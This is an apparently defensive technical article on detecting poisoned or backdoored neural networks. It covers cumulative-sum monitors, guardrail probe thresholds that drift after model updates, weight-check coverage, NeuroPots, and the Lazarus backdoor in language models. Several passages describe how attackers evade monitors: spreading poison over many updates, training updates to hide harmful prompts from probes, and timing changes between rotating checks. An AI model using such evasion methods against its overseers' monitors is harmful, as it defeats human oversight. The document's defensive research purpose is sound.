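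The sum works better when an attack raises many layers' scores slightly, and the largest score works better when it raises one layer's score a lot. For example, with 20 independent layers, normally distributed scores and an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the sum detects 98% of attacks that raise every layer's score by one standard deviation, while the largest score detects only 20%. If an attack instead raises one layer's score by five standard deviations, the sum detects it 11% of the time and the largest score 96%. A defender who expects both kinds of attack can use both scores and allow each a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

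### Accumulating weak evidence over time

An attacker who spreads poison over many updates can keep every score below the threshold. A cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in factory quality control, adds up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence. The defender first expresses each new score *x*ᵢ in standard deviations from the clean mean:

*y*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*.

The running total is then

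*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. The constant *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift that the defender wants to detect quickly. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long run of low scores from hiding a later attack.

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 random values. The first seven have the normal mean, and the remaining eight come from a distribution with a mean about 1.3 standard deviations higher. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the total crosses the limit at the twelfth value:

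| Value | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

No value in the run is more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a monitor that checked each value separately against that limit would not have raised an alarm. The most extreme value, 2.14, is the fourth, which came before the change.

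The same test detects the earlier attack that used ten updates of length 1.2. Each of those updates scores about 1.25, so it adds 0.75 to the total. Starting from zero, the total reaches 5.25 at the seventh update.

The chapter compares the average number of values before an alarm for the cumulative-sum test and for a fixed limit of three standard deviations. Both tests look for shifts in either direction. When the mean has not shifted, every alarm is false, so a higher number is better.

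| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Fixed limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With weekly updates, one false alarm per 465 updates means about one every nine years. The fixed limit detects large shifts slightly faster, so the chapter recommends running both tests together.

After a rollback, the defender can start the total at *h*/2 instead of zero in case the problem remains. This reduces the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 values to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 values to 430.

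These figures assume that successive scores are independent and that the defender knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the defender underestimates the standard deviation, the limits are too narrow and cause extra false alarms. With the standard recommendation of 25 groups of four or five clean measurements, the estimate is at least 10% too low about one time in ten. One remedy is to resample the clean data many times and widen the limits until 90% of the samples meet the false-alarm target. In the chapter's example with 100 clean measurements, a related test based on a weighted average of past values needed limits about 15% wider.

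The defender should calculate *μ* and *σ* from trusted cases and keep them fixed between deliberate recalibrations. If the defender updates them from recent scores, a patient attacker can raise them, as with the rolling average described earlier. A cumulative sum can also miss a persistent increase smaller than *k*. The attacker who added a push of 0.3 to each honest update increased the update's length by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the sum would usually drift back toward zero. The defender therefore still needs to measure the distance from the original model.

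### What happens to a threshold when the model changes

A legitimate model update can make a good threshold wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this for guardrail probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations to flag harmful prompts. These probes don't detect poisoned models, but they also compare a score computed from activations with a fixed threshold.

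For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe on 3,200 prompts, then used another 1,000 or 5,000 prompts to set its threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with a newer version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the benign data to reduce the influence of any one choice of prompts.

The study covered 16 updates to public models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Phi and Tulu families, with up to nine billion weights. Eight updates started from base models. Six of these produced models that follow instructions, one replaced a base model with a newer base model, and one was the first stage of fine-tuning for OLMo. The other eight started from models that developers had already fine-tuned. Two updates had a second dataset, which made 18 comparisons in total.

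The table shows five of them. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged, and AUC measures how well it ranked harmful prompts above benign ones.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to fine-tuned | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
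| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fine-tuned to preference-trained | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the false-positive rate rose from an average of 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is averaged over the splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates.) In the last case, the probe raised far fewer alarms and detected only about half as many harmful prompts as before. AUC barely changed in either case. Across all 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, while AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

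AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold goes up. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 1, the same threshold flags about 9%, and if it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, about 13%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests. They registered this prediction before seeing the results. The method was less accurate where the rate had changed substantially, with 17 of 22 tests within that factor.

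Short training runs can have the same effect. Fine-tuning one Mistral model for 25 steps on a safety dataset raised the false-positive rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions. With both datasets, the disturbance was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400. Each result comes from one training run, but they suggest that even a short online update can invalidate a threshold.

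A defender can check whether an update has changed the false-positive rate, without new labels, by running the stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the threshold. Across 156 combinations of layer and update, this check identified about 94% of those where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared about 89% of the others. A rule based on AUC identified only 2%.

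### What recalibration restores

Setting a new threshold on the same stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this. It did not always restore the old detection rate. For the first Mistral update in the table, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% after recalibration. Between the update and recalibration, the probe had a detection rate of 79%, but only because it was also flagging 15% of benign prompts.

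Recalibration requires clean stored prompts. When ten of the 1,000 prompts were harmful ones with very high scores, they took the top ten places and pushed the threshold above every benign prompt's score. The probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

An attacker who controls the update can also target the monitor directly. In another experiment, the attackers trained updates to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts substantially reduced detection without triggering either the AUC rule or a check that estimated the false-positive rate. A check using a separate set of labelled harmful prompts caught all three of these attempts, but Shire and Kim added it after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

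The distinction between ranking and threshold also applies to poisoning monitors. After an update, an activation monitor may still rank triggered inputs above clean ones, while its threshold flags far too many inputs or almost none. The defender should therefore remeasure the monitor's false-positive rate after every accepted update. The sizes of the changes may not carry over, because they were measured on probes for harmful prompts and differed greatly between updates. Most of the large changes were in updates from base models, but those tests also used a different input format, so the type of update may not be the reason.

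Recalibrating a poisoning monitor on a poisoned model makes the poisoning look normal, as does adopting a poisoned reference model. Guardrail probes don't have this problem. The defender should therefore decide whether to accept an update before recalibrating. MIST raised more false alarms after a single extra update, and recalibrating it would need new clean updates, not just new clean inputs.

### What a credible test includes

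A well-calibrated threshold controls false alarms, but only tests with real attacks can measure how well it detects them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran about 3,000 experiments. All the experiments used images. They also used the defences' default settings, so the defences might perform better with careful tuning.

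A defence that works on one dataset can fail on another. About 73% of the defences relied on small images of digits or objects, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the experiments, several defences that worked well on digits failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or severely reducing the model's accuracy. Metasift, which selects clean training data, worked best on ImageNet but left models with about 12% accuracy on a smaller set of photographs with 100 classes. A test should therefore include data close to what the deployed model handles, and more than one type of network.

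The test attacks should differ in how they work. The papers' five most-used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and most tests involved visible triggers and wrong labels. Abad and colleagues tested three methods for detecting backdoored models, with ten poisoned models per test. The methods detected attacks with simple patches but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct. Even detecting all ten models would be compatible with a true detection rate of 74%.

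The test should also include easy attacks, because a defence that handles difficult ones can still fail on a simple patch. The share of poisoned data matters too, and Abad and colleagues varied it from 0.5% to 20%. About 58% of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence, although the review's introduction describes such tests as almost never done. For a partial monitor, the test should assume that this attacker knows which layers the defender watches.

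Clean controls show what a defence does when nothing is wrong, which most papers didn't discuss. Abad and colleagues applied 13 defences to models without a backdoor, and on the photographs with 100 classes, average accuracy afterwards ranged from 4% to 82%. Most of these defences alter the model or its training instead of raising an alarm, so the figures are most relevant to monitors that trigger automatic repairs. For a monitor that only raises alarms, the controls should be unpoisoned updates similar in size and purpose to the poisoned ones.

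The main metrics are the detection rate and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test. AUC is a useful addition but can't replace them. The defender also needs to know how often the backdoor worked without the defence, since missing a backdoor that doesn't work is less serious. Running time matters too, since some defences in the experiments failed to finish within ten hours, but only about 5% of the papers reported it. The tests also need repeating. In ten runs of the same attack, the backdoor's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run could make those defences look much better or worse than they are.

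### Acceptance checklist

Before relying on a monitor, the operator should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Have we defined what counts as a case, and can we investigate the number of false alarms we expect each month?
- Did we set the threshold on trusted clean cases and test it on different ones? For a claimed false-positive rate below 1%, did at least 300 independent cases pass without a false alarm?
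- Does the measured rate cover the whole monitor, including every layer and repeated check?
- Did we test simple, subtle and correctly labelled attacks, with enough poisoned models to estimate a detection rate for each?
- Did we test an attacker who knows the watched layers and the threshold, including one who spreads the poison over many updates?
- Did the clean controls include the kinds of update we really make, and did we measure the harm done by any automatic response?
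- Have we measured running time and memory use on our own hardware?
- After each accepted update, will we measure both error rates again, using clean and poisoned test cases that attackers can neither read nor change?

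## How detection depends on how much of the network is watched

A check on stored weights misses any change in the parts it doesn't read, however well the defender sets the threshold. The ideal experiment would rank neuron groups by contribution, watch different numbers of them, and count how many poisoned updates the monitor detects each time. A short literature search found no such experiment on a deployed network. The closest studies deal with a different attack or choose the watched parts by something other than contribution.

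### The closest experiments

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, varied the share of neurons they watched for bit-flip attacks on ResNet-20. When they chose the neurons at random, they had to watch at least 50% of them to detect more than 90% of attacks. Watching that many neurons added 1.82 milliseconds to a classification that normally takes 1.13.

Watching half the neurons is more than simple sampling would suggest. The basic attack flipped an average of 13 bits in this network. If those flips had landed in 13 unrelated neurons, watching about 16% of the neurons would have caught at least one flip in 90% of attacks. Having to watch half is closer to what we would expect if the flips landed in only three or four neurons, so the attack probably concentrates them.

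Liu and colleagues also tried watching neurons with naturally high activations, the closest they came to choosing neurons by contribution. These neurons received a much smaller share of the flips than neurons altered to attract them, a method described below. Their explanation is that a neuron that is highly active on some inputs may not be on others. The difference in detection may be smaller than the difference in flips, because a single flip in a watched place is enough to raise an alarm.

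*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) studied protecting weights rather than watching them, and varied how many were protected. It chose which weights to protect using DNL, its own method for finding the most damaging weights to flip. The table shows the percentage of accuracy that an ordinary bit-flip attack removed with up to ten flips.

| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
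|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87 | 58.83 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87 | 39.08 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30 | 40.51 | 0.21 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90 | 99.80 | 44.30 |

Protecting 1% of the weights was almost enough for three of the models, so protecting a small, well-chosen set of weights can be largely effective against this attack. It was far from enough for MobileNet-V2, which also needed the most checked layers in HASHTAG's tests. The results don't show how many attacks a monitor of the same weights would have detected.

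### When watching fewer weights improves detection

Studies of federated learning come closer to judging updates, because a server must decide which participants' updates are poisoned. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) considers an attacker who joins under several false identities. These fake participants share a goal, so their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. The paper's defence, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of participants whose updates keep pointing in similar directions.

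An attacker can hide the resemblance by adding noise to the updates. Fung and colleagues tested this while varying the share of the model's parameters that they counted as important and used in the comparison, from 0.1% to 100%. The attack succeeded when they used all the parameters and failed when they used fewer than 10%. The likely reason is that the noise was mostly in parameters that had little effect on the model, so ignoring them exposed the resemblance.

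Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) also argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* that unimportant parameters make the comparison less clear. For each parameter, their method finds whether most participants increased or decreased it. It then takes the *k* largest changes in each participant's update and calculates the share that go in the majority direction. The server rejects updates whose share is unusually high or low compared with the median, and those whose overall direction is unusual compared with the current model.

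*FedTrident* compared three sets of weights for separating poisoned models from clean ones: those of the whole model, the output layer, and selected output neurons. The selected neurons produced the most distinct clusters. The attacks made the model mistake one class for another, which mainly changes the neurons for those two classes.

These results are consistent with MIST becoming less accurate with extra layers, although Pawlak and colleagues found that the gap between clean and poisoned tasks grew with more layers. A signature check doesn't lose accuracy this way, because checking another group can only add coverage.

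However, neither *FedTrident* nor the method of Xu and colleagues reduces how much data the server has to read, because both select parameters by how much they changed. The server can also compare many participants' updates, while the operator of a single deployed model usually has only one update at a time.

### Does contribution show where poisoning lies?

The argument for watching high-contribution groups is that a harmful change must affect the network's output. If the output depends mostly on a few groups, changes there can do a lot of damage, so the defender should watch those groups first.

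This works best when the attacker wants to ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. Some attacks with narrower goals also tend to target particular parts of the network. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a defence called Aegis, whose developers observed that targeted attacks on weights often flip bits in layers close to the output. That supports keeping late layers in a fixed selection, but the observation is based on attacks published by then, and an attacker who knew about the selection could target other layers.

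The weakness in the argument is that backdoor neurons can score zero on clean data, as some did in the traffic-sign network. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) reports that backdoor neurons typically do, and that only a small share of a model's neurons carry a backdoor.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It analyses a simple model with a linear part and one unit that can learn to respond to the trigger. If π is the share of the training data that the attacker poisoned, the strength of this unit is

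β = *O*(π),

which means that it shrinks to zero as π does. Clean training never switches the unit on, so a ranking made on the clean reference model would place it at the bottom. The poison then turns it into a trigger detector. Real networks are much more complicated, but the result shows that a ranking can be accurate when the defender makes it and still miss the place where a backdoor later appears.

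Measuring each neuron's contribution can help find a backdoor if the defender measures contribution to the attack's success instead of to ordinary accuracy. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) first reconstructs a likely trigger from the suspect model and adds it to clean images. It then calculates each neuron's Shapley value, which measures its contribution to the attack's success, and removes the neurons with the highest values. This method can locate a backdoor that the defender already suspects, but it can't help choose which neurons to watch before the attack.

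More elaborate contribution measures may not justify their extra computation here either. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) studied a related problem, finding which of several sensors an attacker has tampered with. It compared Shapley values with a simple score that uses each sensor alone. When the sensors' readings are independent, the paper proves that the simple score works equally well with less computation. For two strongly correlated sensors and an attack that adds a constant, Shapley values were better when the correlation was positive and worse when it was negative. Neurons are usually correlated, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but there is no general reason to assume that Shapley values will locate tampering better.

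### Detecting backdoors in inactive neurons

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) show in *Lazare, veni foras* that a backdoor in a language model can be in neurons that are normally inactive. They call the attack Lazarus. A monitor that watches only the neurons that contribute most on clean data would probably miss it.

Zeng and colleagues also tested ways to detect the attack from a model's weights without a reference model. They used 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three base models, and 103 clean public ones. One detector reads a single layer and combines five features of its weights in a logistic regression. Two of the features look for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for the layer, an idea that came from language models' analysis of edited checkpoints. The other three look for patterns that the researchers expected from the design of the attack. They trained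 the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Features | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two based on unusual weight sizes | 91.43% | 32.26% |
| Three based on the attack's design | 80.00% | 9.68% |
| All five | 91.43% | 9.68% |

With all five features, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The random split also put variants of the same base models in both the training and test sets, so the detection rate might be lower for models built on a base model that wasn't in the training set.

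Zeng and colleagues also gave each checkpoint to two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could inspect its weights and run it for up to two hours. Neither received a reference model or any hint about the attack. Astra identified 72.81% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the rest. Opus 5.5 identified 56.14% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It cleared 93.20% of the clean checkpoints but also 41.23% of the edited ones, so its "clean" verdicts were weak evidence. Because both models flagged so few clean checkpoints, an alarm from either was much stronger evidence of editing than an alarm from the feature-based detector.

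The feature-based detector needs to read only one layer because its designers knew where this attack makes its changes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on this family of edits. Similarly, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer at Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that detecting experimental edits doesn't establish that a scanner would detect edits by an attacker who designs around it.

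A defender who does have the base model can compare its weights with the suspect model's. Zeng and colleagues recommend this because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a backdoor of this kind changes a few neurons' weights by a large amount. They don't report a detection rate for the comparison. An overall measure of change could miss an edit to so few neurons, so it makes sense to compare the weights neuron by neuron.

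### How coverage changes with the choice of groups

If the defender can't predict where a change will be, it helps to calculate how often a partial monitor will check the part that changed. Suppose a network has 40 equal-sized neuron groups, the defender can check the weights of 8 at a time, and the monitor detects every change in a group it checks. The last assumption is nearly true for signatures.

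If the monitor always watches the same 8 of the 40 groups, it detects any change to one of those groups but misses changes confined to the other 32. If attackers each picked one group at random, it would detect 20% of their attacks. Repeating the check would not raise that figure, because the monitor would watch the same 8 groups each time.

If the defender chooses 8 new groups at random for each check, the chance of seeing a one-group change is still 20% at the first check. But if the change persists, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten independent checks is

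1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A change to several groups is easier to detect. If three groups are changed, one random choice misses all of them with probability 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38, so it includes at least one of them about 50% of the time. After ten checks, the chance rises to about 99.9%.

The defender can do better by rotating through the groups without repeats. Five checks of 8 groups cover all 40, so the defender finds any lasting change within five checks. If the order is fixed, an attacker who learns it can change a group just after it is checked and reverse the change before that group's next check. Secretly shuffling the order for each round makes this harder, but a change may then take up to nine checks to find if its group comes first in one round and last in the next.

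A defender can also combine fixed and random choices, though watching some groups permanently slows detection everywhere else. Suppose 4 of the 8 places go permanently to the groups where a change would do the most damage, and the other 4 go to a random selection from the remaining 36. The monitor detects any change in the first 4 groups immediately. It detects a one-group change elsewhere 11% of the time at each check, or about 69% of the time over ten checks.

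These figures are too high for a statistical monitor, which can miss a change in a group it checks. If it detects only half of the changes it checks, and rechecking the same weights gives the same result, ten random choices would detect about 45% of one-group changes instead of 89%.

### Planting neurons that attract bit flips

Liu and colleagues criticise defences that watch layers chosen in advance. They ran the same bit-flip attack on ResNet-20 three times, using a different batch of images each time to find the most damaging bits. Each run concentrated its 20 flips in a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three runs.

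This is a good argument against relying on one layer, but it doesn't rule out a small set of layers. HASHTAG checked two layers of ResNet-20 and detected all 50 attacks. The stronger part of the criticism is that an attacker who knows which fixed set of layers is checked can search for a way to avoid detection.

NeuroPots makes it easier to predict which weights an attacker will target. The defender picks a few neurons at random, multiplies their activations by a factor γ and divides their outgoing weights by γ. The network behaves as before, apart from small rounding errors, but an attacker is more likely to target those outgoing weights.

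If a neuron has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to the next neuron. Scaling with γ = 3 triples the activation to 6 and cuts the weight to a third, 0.2, so the contribution is still 1.2. But a bit flip that adds 1 to the weight now raises the contribution by 6, compared with 2 before scaling. The standard attack searches for weights with large gradients, which grow with the activation, so it tends to find the planted neurons.

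The monitor only has to check the weights leading out of those neurons. It compares their sums with stored values and, if a sum differs, replaces the affected weights with clean copies from protected memory. The defender varies the neurons' positions and keeps γ moderate so that these neurons don't stand out as the most active in their layers.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers and one speech classifier. They used three ordinary bit-flip attacks and four by attackers who knew how the defence worked but not where the planted neurons were. Some of these attackers avoided the weights with the largest gradients, and others avoided the most active neurons. The detection rate was 100% for all seven attacks on all six models. On average across the models, restoring the planted weights brought accuracy back to within three percentage points of the original in 85% to 90% of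 ordinary attacks and 75% to 82% of informed ones.

On ResNet-20, the defence needed to watch only 2.8% of the neurons, which added 0.11 milliseconds to each classification. It had a higher detection rate and ran faster than two earlier methods that watched sensitive weights, including the weight-encoding method that Liu and Wen helped develop in 2020. The comparison did not include HASHTAG.

Planting the neurons without retraining lowered the models' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Planting them also made some models much easier to damage. The basic attack needed an average of 4 flips to ruin ResNet-20 with planted neurons, compared with 13 without them. If the check fails, the model is worse off than it would have been with no defense.

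An attacker who knows exactly where the planted neurons are can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues planted more neurons in the sensitive layers and reduced the activations of other vulnerable neurons. An attacker who avoided all the altered neurons in ResNet-20 then needed 243 flips instead of 14. The monitor still would not detect this attack, but the extra flips are probably enough to deter one that uses Rowhammer. *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25 flips is difficult and 50 is an upper limit.

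The defence offers less protection against attacks that don't search for damaging bits in this way. Liu and colleagues did not test backdoors inserted through bit flips and list them as future work. The one-flip backdoor described earlier is a particular concern because the monitor has only one chance to find a change in a planted neuron. Poisoning the training data also doesn't involve this search, so the same mechanism would not direct changes to the planted neurons.

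### Later assessments of NeuroPots

Kummer and colleagues tested NeuroPots on graph neural networks, which process data made up of connected points, such as molecules. It detected nearly 100% of attacks, but it couldn't detect changes outside the planted neurons, so the operator couldn't tell whether a repaired model matched the original. After 15 bit flips by an attack designed for graph networks, NeuroPots restored the exact original weights in only 5% of cases.

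Crossfire, Kummer and colleagues' alternative, did so in 41% of cases. It plants neurons where the gradients are largest instead of choosing them at random, and it also hashes every layer. When a layer's hash changes, hashes of its rows and columns show which weight to repair. For example, if the hashes of the third row and the seventh column have both changed, the damaged weight is where they meet.

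Crossfire therefore uses planted neurons mainly to help with repairs, and checks all the weights to detect changes. Hashing took about a tenth of the time needed to run even a very simple graph network layer, so there was little reason to leave any weights unchecked in these tests. There might be more reason to skip some weights in a large language model that the defender wanted to check many times a second.

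A later training method reduces the number of planted neurons the defender needs. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) trains networks to have fewer weights that cause serious damage when changed. When the number of planted neurons stayed the same, an attacker needed twice as many flips to lower these networks' accuracy by ten percentage points. The defender could instead get the same resistance with 60% to 80% fewer planted neurons. These figures measure how hard the model is to damage, not how often the monitor detects an attack.

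### Combining partial checks with full comparisons

The table compares the options for the network with 40 equal groups, again assuming that the monitor detects every change in the parts it watches.

| Choice | Read at each check | Lasting change to one group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 groups | Seen at the first check or never | Attackers can avoid the watched groups |
| Random | 8 groups | 20% at the first check, 89% within ten | Brief changes can pass unseen |
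| Rotating | 8 groups | Certain within five checks, or nine with shuffling | Brief changes can pass unseen |
| Planted neurons | A few percent of neurons or less | Likely only if the attack is drawn to them | Backdoors and other methods of attack |
| Full comparison | 40 groups | Certain at the next comparison | Too slow to repeat constantly |

An occasional full comparison is most valuable when the defender always watches the same groups or relies on planted neurons, because the partial checks may never cover the part that changed. Adding one full comparison after every 50 partial checks raises the number of groups read by only 10%, from 400 to 440. A lasting change outside the watched groups then goes unnoticed for at most 50 partial checks.

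If a model should never change and already gets random or rotating checks, adding a full comparison helps less. Fifty random checks have only about a one in 70,000 chance of missing a lasting change to a single group, and a complete rotation covers the whole network. For bit flips, it is reasonable to check the most sensitive groups constantly and rotate through the rest. Planted neurons are worth considering if speed matters more than a small loss of accuracy.

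Updates are different because the operator can compare a candidate with the reference model before releasing it. For the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, reading both copies at 2 gigabytes per second takes 140 seconds. That is acceptable for a weekly update, so there is little reason to sample the weights. The defender should compare all of them but score the groups separately, so that ordinary changes in most of the network don't hide an unusual change in a small part of it.

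Rotating which parts of the network are watched works poorly for monitoring activations, which reveal a backdoor only while the model processes a triggered input. If the network is divided into 40 groups and only one reveals the trigger, a monitor that watches 8 random groups has an 80% chance of missing the first triggered input, and that input may already do the damage. Watching a fixed set of late layers is usually better because their activations can also reflect changes in earlier layers.
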